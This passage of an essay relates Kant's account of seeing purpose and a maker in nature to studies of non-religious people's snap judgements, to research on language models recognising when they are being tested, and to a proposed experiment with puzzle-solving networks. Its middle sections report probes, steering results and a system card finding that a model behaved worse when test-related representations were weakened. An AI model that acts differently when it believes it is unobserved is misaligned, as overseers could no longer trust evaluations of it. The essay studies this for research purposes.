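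People who accept such purposes do not seem much more inclined to believe in God. The correlation between the two was only 0.21 in the first study by Roberts and colleagues, too weak to distinguish from zero in their second, and 0.08 in Beijing. If the idea of purpose regularly led people to believe in an author of nature, we would expect a stronger correlation.

### Whether non-religious people see a maker

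Someone can agree that trees produce oxygen for animals without implying that anybody arranged the trees, so agreeing is not yet hypostatising. Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015), in *The divided mind of a disbeliever*, asked directly about a maker. They showed people 120 pictures, including 40 of natural things such as a giraffe, a maple tree and a hurricane, and asked whether "any being purposefully made the thing in the picture". Hurried participants had 0.865 seconds per picture. A control group saw the same pictures but had to say whether a human had made the thing.

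The first study included 127 non-religious adults from the United States and Canada. The second recruited 148 people through atheist and other non-religious organisations in North America. The third tested non-religious people in Finland, where not believing in God is more acceptable. The table gives the average share of natural things for which non-religious participants answered yes.

| Participants | Some being made it: unhurried | Some being made it: hurried | A human made it: unhurried | A human made it: hurried |
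|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American adults | 22% | 38% | 7% | 9% |
| Members of atheist groups | 3% | 16% | 1% | 4% |
| Finnish adults | 12% | 22% | 3% | 8% |

In every group, haste increased the yes answers about "some being" more than the yes answers about a human. A general tendency to press "yes" would have raised both. Religious participants in the first study gave many more yes answers, but haste raised theirs by the same 16 points, from 64% to 80%. Järnefelt and colleagues conclude that the habit of seeing nature as designed comes partly from how human minds work, not only from religious teaching.

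These studies have some of the same problems as the ones with sentences. The first excluded 166 people, mostly from the hurried groups, though the researchers found the same pattern when they included them. Haste also caused errors that no one would attribute to a hidden belief. When members of atheist groups judged pictures of cartoon characters, they wrongly denied that people had made them 3% of the time without a time limit and 17% of the time with one. That rise was about as large as the one for natural things. The researchers had chosen the cartoons because they are confusing, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that confusion explains part of the rise for natural things. In the Finnish study, the rise for "some being" was only 5 points larger than the rise for "a human". After the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about God and nature, the effect of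 haste in that study fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Even when hurried, members of atheist groups denied a maker for 84% of the natural things. Only 25 of these people were in the group asked about "some being", and their answers varied so much that a few people probably account for most of the rise. Some non-religious people may therefore make the slip Kant describes, but these results are far from showing that everyone does.

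People in all three studies were also more likely to see a maker if they agreed with statements such as "Nature is a powerful being". Some of them may have been expressing an open belief about nature rather than a suppressed belief in God. Kant thought it more modest to speak of nature than of God, but these answers suggest that people can personify nature almost as easily as God.

### Language models that recognise tests

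A language model, unlike nature, certainly has a trainer, and researchers can examine its internals. Several groups have studied *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They have asked models directly, counted unprompted remarks about tests, and looked for an internal representation that differs between the two settings.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. So the models could often recognise a test when asked to look for one.

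They may have recognised it mainly by its format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detection largely failed when the researchers moved material from one format to another, with a best score of 0.622. Even a neutral rewording of one set of questions disrupted the answers of 13 of 36 models. The models still contained the information, though. The researchers tested this with a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to the numbers inside a network to see whether it can sort one kind of input from another. A probe fitted to the original format still scored at least 0.98 after the change that had spoiled the models' answers.

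Unprompted remarks are less common than correct answers to a direct question. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit contained remarks by the model that it might be in a test. OpenAI had reported similar remarks by GPT-5 the month before. Such a percentage depends on how artificial the test situations are, so it does not measure how often a model recognises tests in general. Anthropic also found that the model behaved worse in some situations when internal representations connected with the idea of a test were weakened, which suggests that these representations affected its behaviour as well as its remarks.

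The gap between remarks and representations is clear in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six openly available models. In every model, a probe could tell real conversations from prompts in three collections of test questions, with an AUROC above 0.7. Another language model scored the six models' texts from 0 to 3 for remarks about being in a test, and at least 93.9% of the texts got a 0. The probe's reading and the remark score were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.19. Artificially strengthening the pattern that the probe had found raised the remark score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

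A count of remarks alone would therefore miss most of what the probe detects. But the probe may be detecting something other than the idea of a test. One of the collections consists of school mathematics problems, which differ from conversations in subject and style whether or not they are used as a test. Strengthening the pattern made the models write about tests more, which suggests that the pattern has at least some connection with the idea of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* similarly found that changing the representation altered a model's behaviour on three tasks, while random changes had no effect. On one task, the altered model labelled every ordinary prompt a test.

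### Recognition is not inference

All these models learned about trainers and tests from text, including exam papers, published collections of test questions, and articles about how companies test AI systems. When such a model recognises a test, it matches what it sees to something it has read about, rather than working out from its tasks alone that somebody must have set them.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* supports this explanation. It examines four stages in the training of one family of models, Olmo 3. The difference between tests and ordinary conversations was already there in the base model, before the later stages that turn a predictor of text into an assistant. Those stages made the pattern more stable. Separating a mathematics exercise from a chat should help a model predict text, because different words tend to follow each.

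Needham's question adds another difficulty, since it gives the model the hypothesis that it would have to think of for itself. A model can also recognise a test without representing a trainer, just as a person can recognise a page of exercises without knowing whether a teacher or a program wrote it.

The studies also do not show whether a model treats "this is a test" as a working premise or as a fact. A probe may give a high reading in either case, and a model that writes "this may be a test" has not asserted that it is one. So the studies provide little evidence about the move from assuming something to asserting it, which worried Kant.

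### Learners that have never read anything

Learners trained without text would be a better test. Researchers have studied the internals of several, but to answer other questions. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Probes could read the board's state from the network's internal numbers with about 98% accuracy. That year Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, represented many of the concepts that human players use, such as threats to the king.

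The puzzle game Sokoban is closer to the case of the learner with doors and keys. A player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. Researchers often use levels with four boxes and four marked squares, so every box has a use. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found that a network trained on such levels represented where it was going to push the boxes, and that changing these representations changed its moves. None of these studies looked for a representation of whoever had set the tasks.

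Filtering a language model's training text is harder than it sounds. Cameron Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from some models' training data to see whether those models would choose harmful actions less often. Data filtered this way can still include text about teachers, employers and people who make puzzles. Even a training set made up only of books from before 1900 would contain nothing about machine learners but would probably include Paley's watch argument.

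An experiment on inference from tasks alone should therefore start with learners that have seen no text. Researchers could train four groups of networks on puzzles with doors and keys. In the puzzles for two groups, keys snap after use, while in the rest it makes no difference whether a key has already been useful. A program draws all the puzzles in advance, so nothing a network does can affect the next one. One group of each kind also plays a separate game against an opponent that blocks whatever route the network took last, so only these groups have met something that responds to them.

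Each network then gets its first puzzle with a gap beside the door. It goes through the gap and has to predict whether the next puzzle will have one too. If it predicts that the gap will close because it has just gone through, it is treating the source of its puzzles as something that responds to it, although no puzzle has ever done so.

Suppose the networks that have played the opponent assign a 0.40 chance to the gap closing if their keys snap and 0.25 if they don't, while the networks that haven't played one assign 0.20 either way. Purposive structure would then have made networks more likely to expect an agent, but only if they already had something like the concept of one. If the networks that had played the opponent assigned 0.40 with or without snapping keys, they would just be carrying over a habit from the other game. The most surprising result would be for snapping keys to raise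 the figure among networks that had never played an opponent. That result would also be the closest to Kant's view that we personify an idea because of the way reason itself works.

The predictions alone would not show what produced them. Researchers could look for the internal pattern that represents the opponent in the other game and check whether it also appears during the puzzles. They would have to alter the pattern as well as read it, because a probe can pick up information that a network never uses. If altering it changed what the network expected of the gap but not which key it tried first, the pattern would be functioning as a representation of an agent, separate from the rule about keys.

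Researchers could use the same networks to test whether the illusion persists after it has been exposed. After hundreds of puzzles in which the gap stays open, a network should learn to expect it to stay open. Some networks, including the one Bush and colleagues studied, go through several rounds of internal computation before each move. Researchers could fit one probe to the first round and another to the last. If the first probe still indicated a closed gap when the last correctly indicated an open one, the network would resemble Kant's astronomer, to whom the moon still looks larger even though he knows it isn't.
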